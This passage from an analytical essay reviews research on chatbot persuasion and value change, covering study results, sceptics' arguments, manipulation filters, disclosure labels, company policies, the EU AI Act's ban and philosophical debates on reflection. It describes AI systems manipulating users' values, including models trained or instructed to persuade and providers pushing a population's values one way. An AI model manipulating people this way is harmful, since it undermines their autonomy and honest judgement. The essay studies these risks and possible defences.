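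The two-week result is much less secure. Between the second and third ratings, the high-rated control acts fell significantly, as regression to the mean would predict, while the acts that the chatbot had pushed down hardly moved. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed. Regression would affect both sets, so if the effect had lasted in full, the persuaded ratings should have fallen further too. A natural explanation is that the persuasion partly wore off while regression pulled the ratings down, and the two roughly cancelled.

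Teng and colleagues do not report the decisive test, which would compare the whole change from first rating to last between persuaded acts and control acts with similar first ratings. They do report that, overall, participants had moved further in the chatbot's direction than the controls after two weeks (p = 0.043), but that comparison pools high-rated and low-rated control acts, whose movements can cancel out. Their claim that the effect grew stronger has even less support, because the ratings just after the conversation and two weeks later did not differ significantly.

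#### Whether the chatbot changed values

The choice of control also makes the immediate effect hard to interpret. Participants had 13 seconds to give their first rating, then spent five minutes thinking about either the act or cats and dogs. People who think about an act for five minutes may come up with an excuse for it if they first condemned it, or an objection if they first excused it. Nearly every push was in the direction that further thought would take people anyway. A chatbot that discussed the same acts without favouring a direction would have been a better comparison.

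It isn't clear that values changed, either. The descriptions were one sentence long, and the chatbot could suggest possible facts, such as pressure on the manager or harm to other employees. Someone who imagines the manager was under pressure may judge him less harshly without changing their standards. To show a change in values, an experiment would have to test whether people also became more lenient about favouritism in cases the chatbot never mentioned.

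Teng and colleagues suggest that AI's influence may last longer than ordinary social influence, since earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions faded within three days. But their study didn't include human persuaders for comparison. It provides fairly good evidence that a chatbot can shift moral ratings for a few minutes, but weak evidence that the shift lasts. Repeating the study with several hundred people and matched controls would be cheap and well worth doing.

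### The sceptics' case

In a survey cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI being used to manipulate public opinion. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that such fears are probably exaggerated. It argues that most people will continue to see little political news, and that it will remain difficult to change a whole population's opinions durably.

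The main obstacle is getting people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in their experiments with human experts, and the conversations on policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without being paid. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs between $48 and $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Most of the money goes on reaching people, so producing arguments more cheaply doesn't help much.

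This argument is strong for election campaigns but weak for the companies that run popular chatbots. Those companies don't have to buy people's attention, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

Another objection is that effects found in experiments shrink outside them. The follow-up surveys support this, since most of the change had disappeared within months, much as it did in Kalla and Broockman's experiments with canvassers. But about a seventh of the AI's effect remained in the 2026 follow-up. If the effect had shrunk by 60% every month, roughly the rate the 2025 experiments found for the first month, only about a ten-thousandth would have been left after ten months. The two sets of experiments used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than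 the rest.

Sceptics also expect rival messages to cancel out. In Lin's experiment, chatbots for Harris and for Trump each moved people towards their candidate, so if every voter talked to both, the net effect would probably be small. But the messages cancel out only if both sides make roughly equal effort, and campaigns do not always make equal use of a new technology.

Nieman Lab reported that campaigns and their supporters had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements for the American midterm elections of November 2026, and that about 90% of these advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. This is good evidence that campaigns want to use AI, but it isn't evidence that the advertisements worked. Advertisements also can't answer viewers' doubts, so they lack the advantage that made conversations more persuasive in the British experiments. According to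 Vargiu and Nai, political advertising of any kind realistically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. Some campaigns now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, which would better test the laboratory findings.

### How persuasive AI could become

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it did at general intelligence. AI is now more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations with strangers. But "superhuman persuasion" can also mean being able to convince almost anyone of almost anything, and AI came nowhere close to that in these experiments. About half of the people who had opposed a policy still did not support it after talking to the AI.

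Models seem to become more persuasive fairly slowly as they get larger. In the 2025 experiments, training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power as the largest models of that time would gain only about three points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, so how developers refine a model after its main training may matter more than its size. The average shift in the 2026 experiments was about 13 points, only slightly more than the 12 points the best standard model achieved a year earlier.

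Hackenburg and colleagues also gave models extra training in persuasion. It made open models, which anyone can download, about 2.3 points more persuasive, but added less than one point to commercial models. One small open model became at least as persuasive as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. So a persuasive AI need not be expensive or under a large company's control, though this training did not make any model impossible to resist.

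These results make extreme persuasive power look less likely in the near future, but they don't rule it out. The AI had a few minutes with each person, used only text, and usually argued for ordinary policies that many people already supported. It could not become a trusted friend or learn over months what each person responds to. The finding that tailoring adds little may not apply to an AI that has known someone for years. Ethical rules also prevent researchers from testing whether an AI could persuade people to accept something monstrous.

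Dai's fear of extremely persuasive but wrong arguments would be justified if people often accepted false claims without realizing it, even if no AI could convince everyone. The experiments with human experts found people doing this on a small scale.

### From individual shifts to a changed civilisation

A shift too small to matter to any one person can still matter to a society. Suppose opinions on some question form a bell curve centred on 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 25. Raising everyone's score by two points, about as much as remained in the 2026 follow-up, would move about 3% of people from below 50 to above it. An even split would become 53 to 47, enough to decide a vote, though hardly anyone would feel their views had changed.

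To change a civilisation's values, small shifts would have to add up. How far they add up depends on the size of each shift and how quickly it fades. Suppose each conversation moves someone by three points, and a third of any accumulated shift remains after a month. With regular conversations, the total shift grows until each new conversation only replaces what has faded since the last one.

| Conversations | All push one way | 60% push one way, 40% the other | Evenly divided |
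|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 4.5 points | 0.9 | 0 |
| Weekly | 13 points | 2.7 | 0 |
| Daily | 83 points | 17 | 0 |

The daily figures are surely too high, because people would hear the same arguments repeatedly and some would get annoyed and stop listening. Nobody has measured how quickly repeated conversations become less persuasive. But the table shows why a single 14-minute conversation is a poor guide to what years of use might do, and why a competitor that pushes the other way is such good protection.

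The most dangerous case would be a dominant provider that pushed users' values in the same direction for years. Each of these conditions exists in part. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, more than a tenth of humanity. People can still switch to a rival, but that helps only if the rival doesn't push their values the same way. Rahman and colleagues found that three companies' chatbots shifted people's priorities in the same direction without anyone intending it.

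AI could also be deliberately made to push people in a consistent direction. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a dispute have equal access to AI, its developers can decide which positions it will argue for. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* is sceptical about most kinds of AI persuasion, but it lists government control over AI development as one of the main ways AI could affect politics, because a regime could build its preferred version of events into the technology. A government that permitted only one chatbot would remove the competition that sceptics' arguments rely on. If it also used that chatbot to teach children, it would combine cheap individual conversation with the conditions under which the Chinese and German governments had most success.

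The effects of years of exposure are the hardest to study. Many people have used chatbots for several years, but none of these experiments tried to persuade the same people for years, and the longest follow-up was about ten months. None of them documents a provider using a popular chatbot to push a population's values in one direction over a long period. The best experiments therefore measure individual steps towards such a change, and whether those steps add up is still a guess.

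Such influence might also be hard to detect in time. Researchers detected the effects of China's new textbooks because some provinces adopted them later than others. If nearly everyone used the same chatbot and it influenced them all in the same way, researchers would have no unaffected group to compare them with. Surveys would show values changing, but people could easily mistake the change for ordinary value drift or moral progress.

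## Whether people can be protected from manipulation without being cut off from argument

Someone who never listened to anybody would be safe from manipulation, but nobody could show them when they were wrong. A good defence has to stop manipulators and still let critics through. Dai doubts that anyone knows how to make one, because he thinks attackers have a built-in advantage.

### Why attack may be easier

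Dai points out that an AI trying to change someone's values can easily measure its success by checking whether the person now accepts the new values or has started doing things that benefit the AI's owner. Developers can use that measure to train the AI by trial and error. An AI meant to defend people is harder to train because it has to tell manipulation from useful information and discussion, and nobody knows how to label enough examples correctly.

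The defender could fall back on blocking everything. Dai notes that this would mean blocking other people too, since a friend may be repeating what somebody else's AI told him. He thinks such isolation would badly damage a person's moral development. For example, a slave-owner who blocked every attempt to change his values would also have blocked the abolitionists' arguments.

But an attacker can easily check only what people say at the end of a conversation. People can pretend to agree, and it's much harder to check what they will value next year. In the British experiments, most of the AI's effect on opinions disappeared within months, so an AI trained on immediate results may learn to produce changes that don't last.

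Defenders have some advantages too. A person's own AI can read each message first and compare it with what thousands of other users have received. It can then catch warning signs, such as a stranger who claims to be a nurse to one user and a soldier to another. The AI can also explain to its user how their mind was changed and ask whether they still approve of the change. But this check works least well for the most thoroughly manipulated people, because they would say yes.

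Dai seems right that attackers can measure their progress more easily than defenders can, and so can probably improve faster. But whether they win also depends on who controls what reaches the target.

### People who can afford to stop listening

Dai describes a second asymmetry, between people with simple values and people who are unsure of theirs. Someone who only wants to glorify their god, or to advance technology as far as possible, sees no need for further moral development. They can tell their AI to block any message that might change their values, and lose nothing they care about. Someone who is unsure what is right can't do this, because the blocked messages may include an argument they need. An unaligned AI with a simple goal has the same advantage as people with simple values.

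Dai wouldn't want to corrupt people who roughly share his moral outlook, but he might be willing to manipulate someone whose values were very likely wrong, especially if that person was trying to manipulate him. If many people reason like this, they could end up manipulating each other, with every side believing it is defending itself.

Refusing to listen to arguments protects a person's values better than it protects their beliefs. A man who cares only about technological progress still has to work out which projects will advance it, and a rival could deceive him about that. If he blocks everything that might mislead him, he will also fall behind on the science.

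People who are unsure of their values can stay open to argument without listening to everyone. They could ignore unsolicited messages, discuss ethics with friends and read old books, which nobody wrote to exploit them in particular. But old books contain little about new questions, such as how to treat copied minds, and an AI could still choose which old books they see.

Rival AIs could bargain instead of fighting, but, as Dai told Shah, the terms would reflect how strong each side was. Suppose a group with simple values and a group with uncertain values each control half of the world's resources. If they tried to manipulate each other, the simple group would end up with 70% and the uncertain group with 20%, and the other 10% would be wasted. A truce that split the saved 10% equally would give them 75% and 25%. The uncertain group should accept, even though it would lose half of its original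 share.

The side that turns out to be worse at manipulation might get better terms if the two sides make an agreement against it early, before either knows who will be better at it. Each side would also have to verify that the other was keeping its promise, so they would have to agree on what manipulation is.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. An invented case shows how much they differ. A campaigner shows Tom a ten-minute film about one pig on a factory farm. The film is very moving and everything in it is true, but it leaves out the farm workers, who would lose their jobs if people stopped buying pork, and poor families, who would pay more for food. Tom gives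 up pork and comes to believe that animals matter much more than he had thought.

The strictest version of the first account counts only influence that bypasses reasoning entirely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. That excludes the film, but also guilt trips, which most people would call manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Tom knows that the film is meant to move him and could easily look up what it leaves out, so it probably isn't manipulation by this definition either. That would change if one AI controlled everything he read. A still broader version counts any non-rational influence. It would probably include the film, but also dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

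According to the trickery account, manipulators try to make people adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something minor. Philosophers disagree about whose standards decide what is faulty, and some use those of the person doing the influencing. On this version, the campaigner isn't manipulating Tom, because she thinks his horror fits the facts and that the jobs matter little in comparison, but a cynical advertiser who showed him the same film to sell soya sausages would be manipulating him. This version implies that an AI that sincerely held terrible values could convert people to them without manipulating anyone.

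Others use an objective standard. Whether the film is manipulative then depends on how much a pig's suffering really matters compared with jobs and cheap food. But that is the question Tom was trying to answer, and a defending AI would have to answer it before deciding whether to let him see the film.

The pressure account covers nagging, emotional blackmail and other ways, short of coercion, of making someone worse off for refusing. Tom was under no pressure, because he watched the film alone and nobody would have minded if he had gone on eating pork. He would have been under pressure if the campaigner had threatened to end their friendship. A defending AI could recognise many such threats without settling any moral question, but it would not block the film. Most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one kind of manipulation.

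*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential, but argues that it fails where it matters most. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes an alternative by Michael Klenk. In his view, manipulators are negligent because they don't care whether their method reveals any reason for the target to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants. By this standard, the campaigner isn't manipulating Tom if she chose the film because it shows what such farms are like. An AI that tested 10,000 films and chose the one after which the most people gave up pork would be manipulating him, even if it chose the same film.

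Klenk's account fits Dai's fears best, because Dai worries about an AI that searches for whatever works. Regulators can also apply the account by examining how developers trained the AI. But it doesn't help a filter that has access only to the message.

Some defenders of "nudges", which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, argue that choosing a presentation can't be manipulative in itself, since every presentation favours something. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, but even a surgeon who gives both figures has to give one first. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another, but a man still isn't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door. An AI can't avoid influencing people by how it describes things either, but it can avoid choosing descriptions for their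 effect.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation, but he thinks an approximate one is enough for a law against the worst forms. That seems right for scams and threats. An approximate definition is less useful for moving, one-sided appeals like Tom's film, which have helped to spread both good and terrible values.

### What a filter would block

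Suppose an AI filters someone's messages and correctly classifies 90% of the manipulative ones and 90% of the honest ones. If 50 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, the filter blocks 45 of them, but it also blocks 95 of the 950 honest ones. About two thirds of the messages it blocks are honest.

The filter still does some good. Only five of the 860 messages that get through are manipulative, so the share falls from 5% to about 0.6%. How many legitimate messages the filter wrongly blocks depends on how accurate it is and how common manipulation is.

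| Manipulative messages per 1,000 | How often the filter is right | Manipulative messages blocked | Honest messages blocked | Share of blocked messages that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 99.5 | 96% |
| 50 | 90% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 50 | 99% | 49.5 | 9.5 | 16% |
| 500 | 90% | 450 | 50 | 10% |

Greater accuracy would help a lot, but accuracy is hard to measure when people disagree about which messages are manipulative. If the filter blocked Tom's film, philosophers would disagree about whether it had made a mistake.

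The filter would also probably block the most important honest messages more often than the rest. Suppose 100 of the 950 honest messages are serious challenges to the person's moral views. These are likely to be emotional, unfamiliar and persistent, so they look more like manipulation than the other honest messages do. If the filter blocks 60 of them and only 35 of the other 850, it still lets through 90% of honest messages. But the person has lost more than half of the arguments that might have improved their values.

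An attacker can rewrite any message the filter stops. If each new version has a separate 10% chance of getting through, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts and a 90% chance within 22. In practice the versions would resemble one another, so it would take more attempts. But AI makes it easy to generate many versions, and a message that gets past one person's filter will probably get past every other copy of that filter.

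A filter could label suspicious messages instead of blocking them. A false alarm would then waste a few seconds of the reader's time, but they could still read the argument. A label gives less protection, though, if people ignore it.

### Warnings and lessons

Since 2 August 2026, European law has required certain AI systems to tell users they are dealing with AI and to mark content they generate or alter, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Such disclosure seems to do little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans policy messages written by AI. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points out of 100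 on average. More than nine in ten people believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

Telling people that someone wants to persuade them might help more, but the Americans in Lin's election experiment knew this and still changed their views. Disclosure is more useful against impersonation, such as a scammer imitating a relative's voice, because it corrects a false belief about who is speaking. It does very little to protect people's values.

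Teaching people to recognise manipulation has had small benefits. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating, false choices and emotionally manipulative language for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). They ran some as advertisements on YouTube and, within a day, asked viewers to identify a technique. In this test of 22,632 people, the videos improved recognition by about 5%.

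Lessons in spotting fake news can also make people too suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) re-analysed earlier studies of games that teach this skill. They found that players mostly became more likely to call any news false, not better at telling false news from true. Like a filter that blocks too much, these players rejected honest messages along with dishonest ones.

Teaching people to recognise scapegoating may protect their values as well as their beliefs, since they may be slower to hate the group a speaker blames. Lessons about emotional language are riskier, because reformers with a just cause use it too.

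### AI advisers

A personal AI could check what its user reads and hears. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes software that underlines misleading claims and loaded language, and explains each problem in a line. Another tool would show how often a public figure's past claims and predictions were right.

Forethought estimates that using AI to check everything a person reads in an hour would take three million tokens (short pieces of text), assuming 30 pages an hour, 20 sentences a page, and five AI calls of 1,000 tokens each per sentence. At late-2025 prices, this would have cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. Thousands of readers could share the cost of checking a popular article, but one person would have to bear the full cost of checking a private conversation with a chatbot, which is the form of AI persuasion that has worked best in experiments.

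Forethought reports no trials of these designs. The closest evidence is Costello's experiment with conspiracy theories, which showed that an AI can correct false beliefs. But lying seems to add little to an AI's persuasiveness, so even a perfect fact-checker, which would find no errors in Tom's film, might not hinder a manipulator much.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) comes closer to protecting values. It describes a "guardian angel" that would detect when someone was about to act against their stated values, for example by sending a cruel email, and suggest that they wait or rewrite it. A second tool would ask questions to help people work out what they want. A third would choose posts that people are still glad to have seen days or weeks later, instead of those that keep them scrolling.

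These tools are meant to help people make choices they will later approve of, so they could protect against passing impulses but would do less against lasting corruption. A tool that holds people to their stated values also protects bad values, so a slave-owner's guardian angel might have warned him against freeing anyone.

An adviser that knows its user well could also be a very good manipulator. Forethought warns of "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices. When a reader of its newsletter worried about subtle bias in the models behind such tools, Forethought agreed that trust was important and suggested testing the models. In one proposed test, researchers would swap the company or ideology attached to a position and see whether the AI's answer changed. This could reveal that an AI favours its maker, but it might not reveal a shift like the one Rahman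 and colleagues found, because the chatbots in their study didn't advocate any position.

Forethought also expects that some of the people who would gain most from help with reflection would be among the least likely to use it. It mentions decision-makers in governments and AI companies as a particular concern.

### Slowing things down

Some defences don't depend on judging messages. AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when researchers limited it to human speed and length, and much of its influence on opinions and priorities fades with time. This suggests that limiting how much a chatbot says at once, and leaving a delay between a persuasive conversation and an important decision, could give people some protection.

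One precedent for such delays is the 14 days that shoppers in the European Union have to cancel most online purchases. People could set themselves a similar wait before changing a will, giving away their savings or rewriting the instructions of an AI that acts for them. The wait would protect them whether a conversation had changed their beliefs or their values, and they could still listen to every argument.

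None of the persuasion experiments tested a delay as a defence. A delay would be of little use in an emergency, or against a chatbot that repeated its message every day of the wait.

### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies have treated the danger differently from one another. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, out of concern about models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

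In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini's replies on policy were much less manipulative when its instructions forbade deception than when they told it to manipulate people, but almost as persuasive. Forbidding deception is worthwhile for the sake of honesty and should reduce the number of false beliefs, but it seems to leave most of the AI's influence on opinions in place.

Companies can also limit a chatbot's influence on people's values by telling it not to recommend anything. The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested had such instructions but still changed people's priorities for a short time. A company's rules also don't apply to an open model that somebody else has retrained to persuade, and they wouldn't protect users if the company itself wanted to influence them.

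### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

- A company puts the AI system on the market or into service, or somebody uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
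- These techniques aim to, or do, substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, such as when an AI learned manipulative tactics from its training data or because they earned it better ratings from people. This is a strength, since much of what Dai fears would happen without anyone planning it.

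The ban protects people's decisions, health and money much better than it protects their values. The guidelines mention influence on how people form values and opinions, but only as part of a test that also requires significant harm. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which gives the official explanation of the ban, singles out harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests.

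The ban does not cover "lawful persuasion". The guidelines also draw on European consumer law, under which even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts people's decisions. So a regulator might conceivably object to how an AI had edited Tom's film, but the ban would be hard to apply because giving up pork does Tom no significant harm. It would be just as hard to apply to a chatbot that gradually made millions of people care less about strangers. The harm might be enormous, but a regulator would have to trace it to particular techniques and distorted decisions.

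The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. A government could try to use this exemption for its own propaganda.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but enforcement has hardly begun. The Future of Privacy Forum says authorities could enforce it from August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says the enforcement rules begin to apply in August 2026. In early 2026 the Forum reported that no authority had announced action under the Act's bans. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of national contact points, seven months after the deadline for naming them. When enforcement of further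 parts of the Act began in August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* said success would also depend on governments giving their authorities enough resources.

In its own report, sent to the EU's governments in May 2026, the Commission admitted that there was too little practical experience to judge the bans. It had examined 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. It singled out problems including scams, political deepfakes and AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. It concluded that the ban on manipulation didn't cover those images, because the systems don't manipulate the victims into doing anything.

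Lawmakers responded with a separate ban on such systems. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They could act quickly because the victims knew what had happened to them and complained. People whose values a chatbot had slowly changed might see nothing to complain about.

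## Whether careful reflection leads people to good values

One of Dai's readers trusted gut feeling rather than reflection to stop people from acting on theories that call for mass killing. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but doubted that gut feelings could guide people in cases like the computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved.

Most of the proposed remedies depend on who is right about reflection. Proposals for a pause in AI development, for an AI that follows idealised humans, and for AI advisers all rely on people choosing better when they think longer in better conditions.

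Besides asking whether the player may switch the game off, Dai asked whether keeping a single stored number counts as saving the creatures, if that number is enough to recreate them exactly. Dai also asked whether the player may delete one of two identical copies running on the same computer, and whether the player owes the creatures happier lives than they would naturally have had.

Another reader answered with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects to irreversibly destroying unique knowledge, thoughts and perspectives. On this principle, switching the game off is wrong unless it is saved first and someone might resume it one day. The principle also permits deleting identical copies.

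Dai tested the principle on two more cases. In the first, two creatures live in separate computers that can't communicate, and one can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. The attacker would lose no knowledge by doing so, because it never had access to the other's mind. In the second, a creature can read the mind of another that is suffering terribly, with no foreseeable end. The principle seems to permit the killing in the first case and forbid ending the suffering in the second. Dai thought the principle left out what the creatures experience. The reader replied that he hadn't claimed it would work in every imaginable case.

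Dai used intuition to reject a theory, as the first reader had recommended. But the intuitions that helped were about suffering and killing for gain, which are familiar even when the victims are not. They help much less in deciding whether two identical creatures count as one or two. Gut feelings have also supported a great deal of cruelty, since many people felt no revulsion at slavery but strong revulsion at interracial marriage. So a feeling that mass killing is wrong deserves a lot of weight, but feeling nothing bad about a new practice is very little evidence that it is harmless.

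### Morality as a competition for status

Dai became more pessimistic about reflection in 2021. He argued that only a small minority of people, notably moral philosophers and AI alignment researchers, suspect they are confused about morality and want to work out what they really value, and that many alignment researchers wrongly assume most people are like this. In his view, ordinary morality is mainly a competition for status. People gain standing by outdoing one another in whatever their group happens to admire, so the competition can take a value that arose by historical accident to absurd extremes while the people taking part feel they are making moral progress.

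His example is respect for parents in China, which became more and more extreme. Eventually people held up as a model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. If AI helped people with such values get what they wanted, the competition might go further.

Dai applies the theory to himself and his online community, which gives status to people who point out careless thinking. He considers himself lucky to have ended up in this competition for status, but admits that outsiders may see it as no different from the others.

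One critic objected that "status" can explain any behaviour after the fact. The objection is fair, because the theory doesn't predict which virtue a society will exaggerate next. Another critic argued that moral rules vary less than they seem to. For example, people with a taboo on sleeping in a position that might "kick the sunrise" share the ordinary view that hurting others is wrong, but mistakenly believe that the sunrise can be hurt.

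The broth fits this reply too, since a loving child might make it after being told that it would save a parent's life. Better medical knowledge would remove that reason, but it wouldn't end the competition, because people could compete through some other sacrifice. People who gain status by being certain also have a motive to avoid reflecting at all.

### Which idealised self to trust

Several proposals for AI rely on idealised values, meaning the values a person would hold if they had more information, more time and thought carefully. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that these idealised values determine what a person should value. This had roughly been Carlsmith's best guess, but he found three problems with it.

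The first is circularity. Somebody has to decide what the idealised person learns, experiences and thinks about, and in what order. If we leave those choices to the idealised person, we need to know who that is before we can begin.

Carlsmith's second problem is that there may be no determinate answer. A nurse might become a contemplative after ten years in a monastery. The same nurse might instead become a political campaigner after ten years in a refugee camp. Both future selves might be well informed, thoughtful and glad of the change, and the facts about the nurse today may not settle which of them is the authority on her values.

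Carlsmith calls the third problem passivity. The view treats people's values as facts about a hypothetical person that they only need to discover, but he thinks people must partly create themselves. They can still be wrong about how to get what they already want. They can also choose to give great weight to what a wiser self would think, but no procedure can make that choice for them.

Different people's idealised values may also conflict. In a later essay, Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's claim that the future would lose nearly all its value if it lacked any one of several things people care about, such as variety or contact with reality. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe full of endlessly repeated bliss, or of people enjoying a simulation. If they still felt that way after reflection, Yudkowsky would consider the future they wanted almost worthless.

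Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. They agree about most everyday questions and often belong to the same social circles. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city but end on opposite sides of it.

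How much this matters depends on whether people who agree about ordinary choices would also agree about extreme ones. Suppose Ann and Ben each score a million possible futures, their scores follow bell curves, and Ann picks her favourite. It will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on her scale. If the correlation between their scores is 0.9, Ben can expect it to be about 4.4 above average on his. At a correlation of 0.5 he can expect 2.4, and at zero he can expect only an average future. Imperfect agreement need not be a disaster, but a complete breakdown would be, and we can't tell from everyday agreement which to expect.

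Carlsmith calls convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He still thinks a great many people would create a far better future than an AI with an arbitrary goal. He doesn't conclude that people should regard one another as enemies, and he warns against judging anyone by what they would do as dictator of the universe.

### Malevolence and fanaticism

David Althaus, who studies risks of extreme suffering, worries about people who, unlike Ann and Ben, don't want to reflect. He is most concerned about malevolent personality traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, and about fanatical ideologies.

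Althaus distinguishes fanaticism and malevolence from ordinary selfishness and bias for two reasons. First, they can resist correction. Fanatical movements usually forbid doubt and treat anyone who questions them as evil. Some malevolent people dislike their own urges and would change them if they could, but others approve of them and regard empathy as weakness. Second, fanatics and sadists may want others to suffer, while selfish people merely fail to help. In a pilot survey by Althaus, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners.

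That figure is striking but weak evidence, because it comes from a pilot and agreeing with a statement has no consequences. Many of those participants might refuse if someone actually offered to build a hell. There is also some evidence that people can change entrenched beliefs. Costello's chatbot durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories that the usual arguments had failed to change, though those people had agreed to a conversation. A leader with powerful AI could avoid such conversations, and Althaus finds it plausible that some fanatics would use AI to make the world fit their beliefs instead of correcting the beliefs.

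He also points out that malevolence makes compromise harder. An altruist can pay a selfish company to use a slightly less efficient method that causes much less suffering. Someone who wants the suffering for its own sake will charge far more to switch, or refuse.

### Values that evolution explains

Reflection might also destroy confidence in values that most people consider good. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that cast doubt on our values because of their evolutionary origin. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. If natural selection gave people their values because those values helped them reproduce, and not because they were correct, people may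 have no reason to hold their moral beliefs either.

Philosophers have used some of these arguments against narrow targets: selfishness, the desire for retribution, and the tendency to favour our own species. The broadest version applies to every moral belief. Dale and Saad point out that it would leave nobody able to say what values an AI should have, and that telling the AI to follow "whatever is truly right" would not help, because choosing that instruction is itself a moral judgement.

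They consider the global arguments the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject one argument than to give up most of what one believes. The arguments also have less force if moral facts depend on people's attitudes. For example, nobody thinks a rule of etiquette is mistaken just because a different history would have produced a different rule.

Evolutionary arguments about moral intuitions are a problem both for people who trust gut feelings and for theorists who dismiss them. Evolution probably shaped both the feeling that killing is wrong and the urge to punish enemies, so we can't decide which to keep based on evolution's influence alone. But a theorist who dismisses the feeling that killing is wrong as an evolutionary relic has to support their theory with other intuitions, which evolution probably shaped too.

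### What the record of moral progress supports

Optimists can point out that people have corrected serious moral errors before. Buchanan and Powell credited culture and institutions with the end of legal slavery and the growth of human rights. *Morality as Cooperation Part I* gives a similar account, in which people developed laws, constitutions, courts, democracy and arms treaties to settle conflicts and restrain one another as their weapons became more destructive.

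If this is correct, much moral progress came from people having to deal with others who could object, rather than from solitary reflection. That is encouraging for open societies, but less so for proposals in which a small group reflects in isolation, because the group might never meet the people, animals or digital minds its conclusions would affect. Technology has also made some wrongs worse. Factory farming, for example, made meat cheaper but caused much more suffering.

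Psychologists have found some signs that moral thinking develops with age. In surveys, people describe themselves as more honest and humble at 60 than at 18. Lawrence Kohlberg gave people a dilemma about whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife, and found that older people tended to give more sophisticated reasons. He placed abstract principles of justice at the top of his scale, but Carol Gilligan objected that this undervalued care for particular people. These two experts on moral maturity disagreed about what the most mature people think, and reflection raises the same problem on a larger scale.

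### A broad basin of attraction

Dai has asked whether human values have a "broad basin of attraction" around the right ones, so that people who start with somewhat mistaken values will correct them over time. In the same way, a marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the same lowest point.

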